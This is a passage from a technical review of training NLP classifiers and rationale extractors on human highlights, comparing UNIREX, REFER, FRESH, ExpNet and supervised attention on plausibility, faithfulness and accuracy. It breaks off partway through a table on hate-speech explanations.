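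They also test binary cross-entropy, Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) and Huber loss, which combines squared and absolute error. Their Huber loss uses half the squared error whenever the mean absolute error is below 1, which is practically always true for scores between 0 and 1, so using it amounts to halving the coefficient on the squared error. As printed, their cross-entropy and divergence formulas are identical for highlights made of zeros and ones. However, the two losses produced different results in their experiments, another sign that the code uses fuller formulas than those printed in the papers.

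The highlights used for comparison can come from a word list instead of annotators. For sentiment analysis, Joshi and colleagues used two existing lexicons of emotionally charged words and treated every listed word in a text as highlighted. This takes almost no work per text, but it ignores context, so "good" would be highlighted in "not good" just as it would be on its own.

Joshi and colleagues include UNIREX in their comparison as a third source of importance scores. To save computation, they trained it with the task and highlight losses but without the faithfulness loss. With separate encoders, the highlights could not then affect the task model. With a shared encoder, the highlights would still change the encoder's vectors, but nothing would train the task model to depend on the words the extractor selects. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the missing loss explains why UNIREX does worse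 than attention and input times gradient in their tests. The tests therefore show how highlight supervision performs without a faithfulness loss, not how the full method proposed by Chan and colleagues performs.

Chan and colleagues also made the opposite substitution, replacing UNIREX's trained extractor with an attribution method. The highlight loss could then train only the task model, as in explanation regularisation. On SST, the scores matched human highlights little better than those of an untrained attribution method, and in some runs worse, while both trained extractors matched them closely. They attribute the difference to capacity, since a trained extractor has extra weights for learning what people mark, whereas the task model must use the same weights to produce human-like scores and predict the label.

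## Four views of what highlight supervision achieves

Researchers hold four main views of what highlight supervision achieves. They disagree about both what training can do and what an explanation is for, so experiments can settle only part of the argument.

### The aims can be reconciled

Chan and colleagues want explanations that are faithful and plausible without making the task model less accurate. Earlier systems usually achieved some of these aims at the expense of the others. Chan and colleagues blame the design of attribution methods and select-then-predict pipelines. If they are right, the earlier trade-offs are weak evidence that the aims themselves conflict.

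Chan and colleagues' remedy, UNIREX, gives each aim its own loss. They expect poor faithfulness from a version trained without the faithfulness loss, and don't claim that highlights alone make an explanation faithful. They also don't claim to remove every compromise, since a user can still favour one aim by raising the coefficient on its loss.

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini think UNIREX still leaves the task model and the extractor too disconnected. They expect a better balance between plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy when the two can adapt to each other, as in REFER.

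Joshi and colleagues have a different reason for expecting the aims to support each other. Many rules can produce the right label. If "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictory hypotheses, a rule based on that one word fits the training labels about as well as a rule that compares the two sentences. A highlight with words from both sentences favours the comparison. They call this an inductive bias, a preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well. They hope a model trained towards human reasons will solve the task more as people do, and so make fewer mistakes when a shortcut stops working.

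Whether plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy have been reconciled depends partly on how their scores are combined, because a high overall score can hide a poor result on one aim. Chan and colleagues use normalized relative gain, which scales scores from 0 for the worst of the methods compared to 1 for the best. They average these values within each aim and then across the three aims, with equal weights by default. A method with 0.3 for faithfulness and 1.0 for both plausibility and accuracy therefore gets 0.77, which beats a method with 0.7 for all three.

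### Plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties

Jacovi and Goldberg give five guidelines for testing faithfulness. Researchers should state which property a test measures, avoid relying on human judgement, correct labels or user performance, and test models that are supposedly interpretable by design as strictly as any others. The guidelines don't mention highlights, but the same reasoning applies to them. An annotator sees the text and the correct label but knows nothing about the classifier, so a highlight records what a model ought to use. Jacovi and Goldberg add that nobody can provide supervision for faithfulness, since people don't know which words the model used. Overlap with highlights therefore cannot measure faithfulness, and highlights cannot teach it directly.

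The arguments above still allow training on highlights, as long as a separate test measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object to pursuing plausibility at all. People give explanations to teach, assign blame or persuade, among other purposes. A person using a classifier wants to understand its decision and has not asked to be persuaded that it is correct. When the prediction is wrong, a system built to persuade works against its user, because an odd-looking explanation might have warned them of the error. They therefore call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

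They illustrate the danger with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A select-then-predict pipeline whose extractor was trained on human highlights wrongly labels it negative. In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". But annotators avoid giving a country's name as their reason. The extractor therefore uses "Iran" to infer that the review is probably negative, but passes only "disappointed" to the classifier. The classifier learns to treat that word as a reliable sign of a negative review because the extractor selects it only when it has already classified the review as negative.

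Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, but the explanation makes the error look like an innocent misreading of "disappointed". The pipeline is still faithful by construction in the usual sense, since the classifier never saw "Iran". Highlight supervision makes this kind of concealment more likely because it penalises the extractor for selecting the word that affected the prediction.

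An extractor can also convey the label through the pattern of its selections. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a network to predict a pipeline's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For FRESH on a news dataset with four labels, the network was right 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the classifier used the pattern. Such a signal would be easy to learn from e-SNLI, because its rules had annotators mark words only in the hypothesis for neutral pairs. An extractor that copies the annotators can signal "neutral" by selecting nothing from the premise.

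Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order of steps. The classifier first decides from the full text, the extractor then selects words, and the classifier must reach the same decision from those words alone. The selected words support the decision but cannot have caused it. UNIREX also predicts from the full text, but its sufficiency loss only encourages the two predictions to match, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg require a match for each explanation.

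Some common tests of faithfulness would fail to detect an extractor that ignores the model. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind many such tests. One is that words contribute separately. Another is that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so they should receive the same explanations. The third is that similar texts with similar predictions should receive similar explanations. An extractor that reads only the text and learns only from highlights gives the same explanations for every model and often gives similar ones for similar texts, so it could pass tests based on the last two assumptions without containing any information about the classifier.

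### The outcome depends on the highlights, the task and the model

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, conclude that there is "no one-size-fits-all solution" for training a model on highlights. They give two opposite reasons why such training might fail to raise accuracy. The highlights may be redundant because the model already relies on the same words, or they may steer the model away from shortcuts that were raising its score. In the second case, training could work as Joshi and colleagues intend and still lower accuracy on familiar data.

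Highlights also vary widely between datasets. In those that Kamp and colleagues used, the marked share of a text ranges from 1% in a task about grammatical phrases to 46% in film reviews. When several people annotate the same text, researchers can keep every word that anyone marked or only the words that everyone marked. The first option includes disputed words, which may be noise or partial evidence, while the second may discard useful information.

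The model's architecture may matter too. BERT can combine each token with the words on both sides of it, while models built to generate text use only the earlier words. Kamp and colleagues therefore thought training attention on highlights might work better for BERT.

Unmarked words also affect the model's predictions. In one film review, the model was more confident in the positive label when given only the marked words than when given the whole text, so the unmarked words had lowered its confidence. In other texts, the unmarked words help. A loss that treats every unmarked word as unimportant would be useful for texts like the film review but harmful where the surrounding words help.

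Kamp and colleagues describe earlier findings as similarly mixed. They report that Hase and Bansal (2022) leave open the question of when explanations help a model, and that Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022) found gains whose size varied between tasks. If the effect depends on the conditions, an average over many datasets may combine gains and losses that have different causes.

This position is hard to refute because almost any mix of results fits it. It becomes testable when researchers say in advance when highlights will help. Kamp and colleagues did this by predicting that highlights would help most when the marked words alone were enough for the model to predict the label.

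### Plausibility as a target in itself

Mihaila (2026) argues in *Learning to Explain* that agreement with human highlights is a sounder measure than faithfulness scores when people in fields such as medicine and law need to understand a decision. Mihaila has three objections to faithfulness scores. First, removing words creates text unlike the classifier's training data, which may itself lower the classifier's confidence. Second, neural networks contain redundant pathways, so removing a word the model used may not change its prediction. Third, nobody has a record of the model's true reasons to check the scores against. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that no such record exists but conclude that researchers need better tests of faithfulness.

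Mihaila's system, ExpNet, is a small network that turns a classifier's attention weights into a score for each token. The classifier is BERT, which Mihaila trains for the task and then leaves unchanged. BERT adds a summary token to the start of every text and predicts the label from that token's final vector. Its last layer has 12 attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights. For each token in the text, ExpNet takes the 12 weights from the summary token to that token and the 12 weights in the opposite direction. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these 24 numbers into one score between 0 and 1. ExpNet has 417 trainable parameters, compared with about 110 million parameters in BERT.

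ExpNet learns from highlights on texts that BERT classified correctly. Most words in these texts are unmarked, and many are easy to recognise as unimportant. To stop them from dominating the training, Mihaila uses focal loss:

focal loss = −α × (1 − p)² × log p

Here p is the probability that ExpNet assigns to a token's correct label, "marked" or "unmarked", and α is a weighting factor. The squared term cuts the loss to a hundredth of its ordinary value when p is 0.9, but only to a quarter when p is 0.5. After training, ExpNet selects every token that scores above 0.5, or the highest-scoring token if none does.

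BERT is frozen, so training ExpNet on highlights cannot change the classifier's accuracy or the words it relies on. Unlike an extractor that reads only the text, ExpNet receives the classifier's attention patterns. However, it learns which patterns accompany human-marked words, and those words may not be the ones that decided the label. Mihaila did not measure faithfulness.

Mihaila tested ExpNet on film reviews, ungrammatical sentences and hate speech, each time training it on the other two tasks. The table gives its token F1 against the test highlights, alongside the scores for the best of 12 attribution methods and a random selection.

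| Test task | ExpNet | Best attribution method | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.258 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.387 |
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.293 |

ExpNet has the highest score on every task, but its result for ungrammatical sentences is weaker than the reported gains suggest. Mihaila gives the gain as 31% in one place and 24.8% in another. Random selection beats all 12 attribution methods on this task, and ExpNet's lead over random selection is 21%. The 95% confidence interval for ExpNet's score extends down to 0.389, almost the random score.

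Some of ExpNet's advantage may come from being able to vary how many words it marks. The attribution methods had to mark a fixed number for each task, such as three words in every film review. On a measure of only how well the scores rank the words, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on ungrammatical sentences and hate speech.

Only the hate speech dataset had human highlights for training, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked the training texts for the other two tasks. The version of ExpNet tested on hate speech therefore learned entirely from a language model's marks. Mihaila says two people independently highlighted the test texts for film reviews and ungrammatical sentences, but elsewhere says they checked a subset of the language model's marks. If they only checked marks, the test may favour an extractor trained on that model's marks.

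Mihaila acknowledges that user studies are still needed to show whether ExpNet's explanations improve understanding or decisions. ExpNet can also explain wrong predictions, although its training and evaluation excluded them. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a persuasive explanation most dangerous when the prediction is wrong.

### Where the predictions differ

The researchers state some of the predictions below themselves, and the others follow from their arguments.

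| Question | The aims can be reconciled | The properties are separate | It depends | Plausibility is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What raises faithfulness scores? | The faithfulness loss, with little cost from adding highlights | Possibly the faithfulness loss; highlights alone give no reason for a rise | Effects vary with the highlights, task and model | No prediction |
| Does the model come to rely on the marked words? | Yes, if training ties its decisions to the explanation | Not necessarily, even if the explanation looks right | In some models and tasks | No change if the classifier is frozen |
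| When does accuracy on familiar data rise? | Rarely by much, since shortcuts already work there | No prediction | When highlights add useful information that the model lacks | Never, if the classifier is frozen |
| Do gains survive a change of data? | Yes, and accuracy should benefit most there | Accuracy gains should not, if the model still uses its old shortcuts | In some models and tasks | Agreement with people should; accuracy stays as it was |

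To find out what raises faithfulness scores, researchers need to train the same system with highlights alone, with the faithfulness loss alone, and with both. If they test only the combined version, an improvement could come from either loss. Even a clear improvement from the faithfulness loss should be interpreted with some caution, because this loss trains the model on nearly the same quantities that comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure.

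A low highlight loss doesn't show that the task model relies on the marked words. In explanation regularisation, the model might learn to produce the right attention weights or gradients while its predictions still depend on other words. If its reliance has changed, attribution methods not used in training should also give the marked words higher scores, and removing those words should affect the predictions more than before.

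Little or no average gain on familiar data would be consistent with both Joshi and colleagues' argument and Kamp and colleagues'. Results on unfamiliar data distinguish the two better. If Joshi and colleagues are right, gains should appear wherever a shortcut fails and the highlights point to a better rule. If gains appear with one model but not with another on the same task and highlights, the model matters more than their argument implies.

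A change of data can also affect each kind of gain differently. Chan and colleagues want the extractor to keep identifying the words the task model uses, even on a task the model does badly. Joshi and colleagues want the model to make fewer mistakes. Mihaila wants the selected words to keep matching those people would choose. If a classifier fails on a new dataset because of the words the extractor selects, the explanation is still faithful even though the prediction is wrong.

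## Effects on plausibility and faithfulness

In the UNIREX and REFER experiments, training extractors on human highlights made the words they selected match those people mark much more closely. This training changed faithfulness little on e-SNLI but clearly reduced it on CoS-E. Adding a separate faithfulness loss usually improved faithfulness, though sometimes on only one of the two faithfulness measures.

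The table gives results on in-distribution test data. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained REFER with the highlight loss, with the faithfulness loss, and with both. They took the scores for the other systems from Chan and colleagues, who used the same encoder. The integrated gradients row is for an ordinary classifier trained with neither loss. Higher is better for comprehensiveness and token F1, and lower is better for sufficiency. The task score is accuracy on CoS-E and macro F1 on e-SNLI.

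| System | Added losses | CoS-E compr. | CoS-E suff. | CoS-E token F1 | CoS-E task | e-SNLI compr. | e-SNLI suff. | e-SNLI token F1 | e-SNLI task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | None | 0.216 | 0.378 | 0.483 | 63.56 | 0.308 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 90.78 |
| FRESH | None | 0.037 | 0.000 | 0.394 | 24.81 | 0.120 | 0.000 | 0.537 | 72.92 |
| FRESH | Highlight | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.698 | 20.36 | 0.143 | 0.000 | 0.776 | 73.44 |
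| UNIREX Dual LM | Highlight | 0.180 | 0.390 | 0.698 | 64.13 | 0.311 | 0.371 | 0.776 | 90.80 |
| UNIREX Dual LM | Both | 0.293 | 0.321 | 0.695 | 62.50 | 0.335 | 0.346 | 0.775 | 90.51 |
| UNIREX Shared LM | Both | 0.390 | 0.424 | 0.693 | 62.09 | 0.353 | 0.356 | 0.772 | 90.59 |
| REFER | Highlight | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.699 | 61.35 | 0.313 | 0.177 | 0.791 | 87.81 |
| REFER | Faithfulness | 0.280 | 0.000 | 0.384 | 63.21 | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.444 | 90.69 |
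| REFER | Both | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.688 | 64.23 | 0.309 | 0.040 | 0.813 | 91.13 |

Small differences in the table mean little. Chan and colleagues averaged scores over three training runs, and the comprehensiveness of their Shared LM on CoS-E has a standard deviation of 0.087. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini give no standard deviations, but they report a second set of e-SNLI scores for REFER with both losses. In that set, comprehensiveness is 0.329 instead of 0.309, token F1 is 0.792 instead of 0.813, and macro F1 is 90.4 instead of 91.1.

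### What the highlight loss adds

On CoS-E, replacing integrated gradients with a Dual LM extractor trained only on highlights raises token F1 from 0.48 to 0.70. Comprehensiveness falls from 0.216 to 0.180, and sufficiency gets slightly worse. On e-SNLI, the same replacement raises token F1 from 0.38 to 0.78, hardly changes comprehensiveness, and improves sufficiency.

Highlights alone can't affect the Dual LM's task model, so this comparison changes only the extractor and measures how well human-like selections explain an ordinary classifier. On e-SNLI, these selections do about as well as integrated gradients, probably because the classifier already relies on many of the words people mark. They do less well on CoS-E.

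The comparison understates the gap on CoS-E because Chan and colleagues limited integrated gradients to three passes in testing too, which makes it a weak baseline. On SST, its comprehensiveness was 0.119 with three passes and 0.265 with 50, while the Dual LM trained only on highlights scored 0.142. They also tested the plain gradient, which needs one pass. On CoS-E, it had a comprehensiveness of 0.331 and a sufficiency of 0.352, both clearly better than the Dual LM's 0.180 and 0.390. Of the formulas tested on that classifier, the plain gradient was the most faithful but matched human highlights least, with a token F1 of only 0.23.

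Comparing REFER trained on faithfulness alone with REFER trained on both faithfulness and highlights better isolates the effect of the highlight loss. Both versions use the same extractor design, although Ghasemi Madani and Minervini tuned the loss coefficients and the share of words selected. On CoS-E, adding highlights raises token F1 from 0.38 to 0.69 but cuts comprehensiveness from 0.280 to 0.121 and worsens sufficiency from 0 to 0.149. On e-SNLI, token F1 rises from 0.44 to 0.81, comprehensiveness stays at about 0.31, and sufficiency worsens by only 0.04.

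The format of CoS-E may explain much of this difference, because its highlights never include words from the answer options. If an extractor keeps only question words such as "friend" and "greeting", the classifier receives the same text for all five options and has no basis for choosing between them. An extractor trained on faithfulness alone can also select words from the options, but the highlight loss discourages this. e-SNLI highlights can cover both sentences, except in neutral pairs, so they usually contain more of the information needed to classify the pair. Neither group tested this explanation.

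REFER's sufficiency of exactly 0.000 on both datasets is suspicious. Pipelines such as FRESH normally score zero because their classifier never sees the unselected words. A classifier that reads the full text would score zero only if its average confidence were the same on the selected words as on the full text. The zeros add to the doubt about whether REFER predicts from the full text in every configuration, so the damage to sufficiency is less certain than the loss of comprehensiveness.

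Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also looked for a trade-off directly by training REFER on CoS-E with every combination of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the coefficients of the two losses. On the validation data, plausibility tended to fall slightly as faithfulness rose. They conclude that REFER cannot improve the balance between the two beyond a certain level on this dataset. This trend is milder than the large drop in comprehensiveness on the test data, so the size of the trade-off probably depends on the settings.

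When Chan and colleagues replaced UNIREX's trained extractor with integrated gradients, training on highlights had little effect on plausibility for these datasets, as for SST. Adding the highlight loss left token F1 at 0.54 on CoS-E and raised it from 0.44 to 0.47 on e-SNLI. On CoS-E, comprehensiveness improved by 0.10 and sufficiency worsened by about the same amount, but both changes are within the variation between runs.

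### What the faithfulness loss adds

Chan and colleagues compared the Dual LM with and without the faithfulness loss on five datasets. Token F1 differs by at most 0.012 between the two versions, so the changes in faithfulness must come almost entirely from the task model. Each cell in this table shows the score with highlights alone, followed by the score with both losses.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Task score |
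|---|---|---|---|
| SST (short film reviews) | 0.142 → 0.319 | 0.255 → 0.167 | 94.86 → 93.81 |
| Movies (long film reviews) | 0.024 → 0.283 | 0.238 → 0.216 | 95.83 → 94.33 |
| CoS-E | 0.180 → 0.293 | 0.390 → 0.321 | 64.13 → 62.50 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.127 → 0.135 | 0.322 → 0.165 | 69.91 → 67.53 |
| e-SNLI | 0.311 → 0.335 | 0.371 → 0.346 | 90.80 → 90.51 |

Both faithfulness measures improve and the task score falls on every dataset. Individual results are uncertain. On the long film reviews, for example, comprehensiveness is 0.283 with a standard deviation of 0.217. The consistency across datasets is more convincing than any single gain. It suggests that training can make a classifier rely more on human-like selections while lowering its task score by up to about two and a half points.

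Each measure responds mainly to the part of the loss designed for it. When Chan and colleagues trained the Shared LM on SST with only the comprehensiveness part, comprehensiveness was 0.350 and sufficiency was 0.310. With only the sufficiency part, the scores were 0.166 and 0.152, and with both parts they were 0.302 and 0.113. Agreement with human highlights hardly changed.

On CoS-E, the extra training made the Dual LM's human-like selections only about as faithful as those the plain gradient produces on the ordinary classifier without extra training. With both losses, the Dual LM has worse comprehensiveness than the plain gradient (0.293 against 0.331) but slightly better sufficiency (0.321 against 0.352).

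In REFER, the faithfulness loss can also change which words the extractor selects. On e-SNLI, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report a token F1 of 0.25 for a version with neither added loss. Adding only the faithfulness loss raises it to 0.44, even though this version is trained without human highlights, and raises comprehensiveness from 0.243 to 0.305. Evidently, some of the words that help the classifier are ones people would mark. But adding the highlight loss as well brings token F1 to about 0.8, so faithfulness training accounts for only part of the resemblance to human highlights.

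In one example, the premise is "A man in green pants and blue shirt pushing a cart" and the hypothesis is "A woman is smoking a cigarette". REFER predicts contradiction with or without the two added losses. With them, its extractor favours "man", "pushing" and "cart" in the premise and "woman", "smoking" and "cigarette" in the hypothesis. These words would make sense to a reader because they describe the two different people and activities.

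When REFER already learns from highlights, adding the faithfulness loss has mixed effects. On e-SNLI, sufficiency improves from 0.177 to 0.040, but comprehensiveness doesn't change. On CoS-E, sufficiency improves from 0.210 to 0.149, but comprehensiveness worsens from 0.183 to 0.121. Letting the extractor and the task model adapt to each other did not make the CoS-E explanations clearly more faithful overall.

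### Accuracy on the same tests

None of these methods clearly improves on the ordinary classifier, which scores 63.56 on CoS-E and 90.78 on e-SNLI. REFER with both losses scores 0.67 and 0.35 points higher, but its two sets of e-SNLI scores differ by more than 0.35 points, and the second set is slightly below the ordinary classifier. The Dual LM trained on highlights alone differs from the ordinary classifier by 0.57 points on CoS-E, even though highlights can't affect its predictions.

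REFER trained only on highlights has a clearer accuracy problem. Its accuracy drops by about three points on e-SNLI, which is unexplained, and is about two points below the ordinary classifier's on CoS-E. Both scores recover when training also includes the faithfulness loss.

Select-then-predict pipelines lose far more accuracy. FRESH answers 24.8% of CoS-E questions correctly when trained without human highlights and 20.4% when trained with them, while guessing would give 20%. A2R, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains its classifier with help from a second one that reads the full text. It gets 21.8% without highlights and 20.9% with them. The highlights cover only the question, which may partly explain the results of the versions trained on them. It can't fully explain them, because both pipelines are close to guessing even without highlights.

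On CoS-E, FRESH trained on highlights matches the Dual LM's token F1, but its classifier performs at chance, while the Dual LM's is right 64% of the time. The two pipelines trained on highlights do better on e-SNLI, with macro F1 scores of about 73 and 77, but still score well below the ordinary classifier.

### Combining the scores

For a measure on which high scores are good, the formula for normalized relative gain is

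normalized relative gain = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

For sufficiency, where lower scores are better, the numerator is the highest score minus the method's score. The faithfulness value is the average of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency values.

On CoS-E, REFER with both losses has a comprehensiveness of 0.1206. Among the 13 methods that Ghasemi Madani and Minervini compare, the lowest score is 0.0010, from A2R trained on highlights, and the highest is 0.3900, from the Shared LM. REFER's value is therefore

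(0.1206 − 0.0010) / (0.3900 − 0.0010) = 0.307

Its sufficiency is 0.1489, on a scale that runs from 0 at best to 0.4240 at worst:

(0.4240 − 0.1489) / 0.4240 = 0.649

The average is 0.478, which matches the published value.

Very different explanations can receive the same faithfulness value. The Shared LM gets 0.500 because it has the best comprehensiveness in this comparison and the worst sufficiency. A2R trained on highlights also gets 0.500, because its sufficiency is perfect by construction but its comprehensiveness is low, with the removal of its selected words lowering the classifier's confidence by only 0.001.

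A method's value also depends on the methods it is compared with. On e-SNLI, Chan and colleagues report a faithfulness value of 0.588 for the Dual LM with both losses, while Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report 0.552 from identical raw scores. The second comparison leaves out several methods, which shifts the ends of both scales.

The ranking can depend on which methods are compared. On CoS-E, the Dual LM with both losses has a combined value of 0.813, just ahead of REFER with both losses at 0.808. Recalculating every value without the four pipeline results puts REFER ahead, 0.72 to 0.60. The pipelines' accuracy is so low that, with them included, the 1.7-point accuracy difference between REFER and the Dual LM covers only 4% of the accuracy scale, compared with 54% without them. The Dual LM's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.34 points, so the accuracy difference may be due largely to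 chance.

The published CoS-E table also contradicts the abstract of the REFER paper, where Ghasemi Madani and Minervini write that their best setting beats earlier baselines on CoS-E by 3% in combined normalized relative gain. In the table, REFER's best value is 0.8075, below the Dual LM's 0.8131. REFER does beat the Shared LM's 0.8051 by 0.3%, so the abstract's 3% may be that figure with a misplaced decimal point.

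REFER does lead on e-SNLI, with a combined score of 0.957 compared with 0.838 for the Shared LM, the next best system from earlier work. Most of this lead comes from sufficiency, where lower is better and REFER scores 0.040 to the Shared LM's 0.356. The Shared LM scores better on comprehensiveness.

In their main result, Chan and colleagues report that UNIREX beats its strongest rival, A2R trained on highlights, by an average of 32.9% across the five datasets. This lead comes entirely from accuracy, because A2R is much worse at the tasks. A2R's average plausibility is practically the same as the Shared LM's, and its average faithfulness is higher, at 0.68 against 0.53.

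### Explanations of wrong predictions

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini split the e-SNLI results for REFER with both losses by whether the prediction was right. About one prediction in ten was wrong.

| Measure | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.802 | 0.701 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.883 | 0.735 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.331 | 0.306 |
| Sufficiency | 0.049 | 0.157 |

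Even when the prediction is wrong, the explanations resemble human highlights fairly closely, with a token F1 of 0.70, not far below the 0.80 that individual annotators reach. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about this situation. The extractor often selects good evidence against the prediction it is supposed to explain.

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini conclude that the model doesn't rely strongly on human-like words when it is wrong. Sufficiency supports this conclusion, since it is about three times as high for wrong predictions. Comprehensiveness supports it much less, because removing the selected words lowers confidence in a wrong label by 0.306, nearly as much as for a right one. It seems more likely that the model still uses these words when it is wrong but combines them incorrectly or also depends on other words.

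### What readers made of the selections

Chan and colleagues also asked five people to judge explanations for 50 SST reviews. The explanations came from two versions of UNIREX, two other systems trained on highlights, and the human annotators. Each system had to mark as many words as the human annotator had.

In the first task, participants saw a review and the selected words, and guessed whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative. In the second, they also saw the model's prediction and rated from 1 to 5 how well the selected words fitted it. The other systems were A2R and saliency guided training, which trains a classifier to make confident predictions from only the words that integrated gradients selects.

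| Selected words | Correct guesses | Rating of fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – |
| Human highlights | 81.2% | 4.00 |
| UNIREX Dual LM, both losses | 83.6% | 3.96 |
| Saliency guided training with highlights | 80.8% | 3.64 |
| UNIREX with integrated gradients, both losses | 72.0% | 3.26 |
| A2R with highlights | 41.2% | 2.97 |

The ratings support the claim that the Dual LM's selections are plausible. On average, participants rated them almost as fitting as human highlights and clearly more fitting than the selections based on integrated gradients. However, agreement between participants was weak, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 for the ratings and 0.25 for the guesses (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

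The guesses are less encouraging, because participants did best when no words were selected. Chan and colleagues scored guesses against the correct label both for reviews without selections and for reviews with human highlights, so the two scores are directly comparable. Showing the highlights lowered the score from 92% to 81%. The sentiment of a short review is usually obvious, and marks on individual words may have distracted participants or made them suspect a trick.

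Chan and colleagues attribute A2R's poor result to its wrong predictions, which often did not match its human-like selections. This doesn't fully explain why participants' guesses matched A2R's predictions only 41% of the time. A2R labels 81% of the SST test reviews correctly, so participants who simply named the true sentiment should have matched its predictions far more often. Either the 50 reviews were unusually hard for A2R or its selections misled people.

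### How many highlights an extractor needs

Highlights cost more to collect than labels, so it matters how many an extractor needs. Chan and colleagues trained UNIREX on SST with highlights for 0.5% to 100% of the training texts. With 0.5%, or about 35 reviews, the area under the precision-recall curve was around 0.75 for both the Dual LM and the Shared LM. With all the highlights, it was 0.86 for the Dual LM and 0.83 for the Shared LM. Integrated gradients, which uses no highlights, scored about 0.50. Results were similar on CoS-E, where 0.5% is only 44 questions.

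REFER needed many more highlights. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini tried 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of them. Plausibility stayed flat up to 10%, and at 50% it was about as high as at 100%. They describe this as effective learning from minimal supervision, although half of the highlights would be about 4,400 questions on CoS-E or 275,000 sentence pairs on e-SNLI. They don't name the dataset they used.

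UNIREX fills half of every batch with highlighted texts, which may explain the difference, since Ghasemi Madani and Minervini describe nothing similar for REFER. With highlights for 0.1% of the data, about one in 31 random batches of 32 texts would contain a highlighted text, so the highlight loss would rarely have any effect.

They also report that REFER's task performance fell as the share of highlights grew, and suggest this is because the model had to learn from the highlights instead of from repeated patterns in the data. The drop is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which REFER does slightly better on each task with both losses than with the faithfulness loss alone. They found no clear relationship between the number of highlights and faithfulness.

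A second model can also reduce annotation by producing the missing highlights. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) did this with 10% of the human highlights in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*. They worked with whole sentences on three tasks from the benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues: fact-checking (FEVER), reading comprehension (MultiRC) and yes/no questions (BoolQ).

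The method starts with an inference model that can already judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. It converts the human highlights into training examples for this model. If a fact-checking claim is true according to the document, each highlighted sentence becomes an example of entailment. If the claim is false, each becomes an example of contradiction. Unmarked sentences become neutral examples. The trained inference model then labels the sentences in all the training documents, and the extractor learns to select the ones labeled as entailing or contradicting the claim, without seeing the human highlights.

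For example, one claim is that the film *Kung Fu Panda* made more than $1 million on its opening day. A sentence in the document gives the figure as $20.3 million. That sentence entails the claim, so the inference model can identify it as evidence even if no annotator marked it.

| Task | Sentence F1, all highlights | Sentence F1, 10% of highlights | Sentence F1, no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
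| FEVER | 83.4 | 80.1 | 38.9 |
| MultiRC | 64.1 | 56.4 | 23.1 |
| BoolQ | 76.0 | 29.6 | 10.3 |

The scores without highlights come from an earlier pipeline that learns from labels and must keep its selections short. Yeo and colleagues find their method about as plausible as full supervision on FEVER and MultiRC, although the gap on MultiRC is almost eight points. On BoolQ, the method misses most of the evidence. Annotators there sometimes marked six sentences in a row, many of which have no obvious connection to the question when read alone. The extractor selects only a fifth as many sentences as the annotators did.

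Even the good result on FEVER relied on supervision beyond the 10%, because the inference model had already been trained on several inference datasets and the method needs labels for the whole training set. The method probably works best when a single sentence can prove or disprove a claim. Yeo and colleagues report no faithfulness scores because they treat pipelines as faithful by construction.

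### Supervised attention on hate speech

In more recent work on detecting hate speech, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) found a similar gain in plausibility, with mixed results for faithfulness. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, they trained BERT on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 English social media posts. Annotators had labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech and marked the words that justified the last two labels.

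The method is a form of explanation regularisation applied to a single attention head. The highlight loss is the mean squared error between the human marks and the attention weights from BERT's summary token to each word. Attention weights add up to one, so they can't all match a target of 1 when people mark several words. The loss is lowest when the marked words share the attention equally, so each of four marked words would have a weight of 0.25.

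Without supervision, the head's token F1 was 0.12. It rose to 0.65 at the setting that Eilertsen and colleagues chose for their main results, and to 0.68 with the strongest supervision. Macro F1 for classifying the posts stayed stable across supervision levels and was 0.682 at the chosen setting. On 7,000 Portuguese posts, token F1 reached 0.77, and classification performance again changed little.

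The rise from 0.12 exaggerates the improvement, because an arbitrary head in an ordinary classifier is a poor explanation. In earlier work on HateXplain, attention from an ordinary BERT classifier had a token F1 of 0.50 and ranked the words slightly better than supervised attention did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.778 against 0.753. Supervision therefore seems to have improved the cutoff between selected and unselected words more than it improved the ranking.

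Earlier attempts to supervise attention on the same dataset did not always improve even token F1. Mathew and colleagues, who created HateXplain in 2021, trained classifiers to match their attention to human highlights. Token F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.51 for a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, but fell from 0.50 to 0.41 for BERT.

Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful, but the scores support this only for sufficiency.

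| Classifier and explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| English: BERT, ordinary attention | 0.447 | 0.057 |
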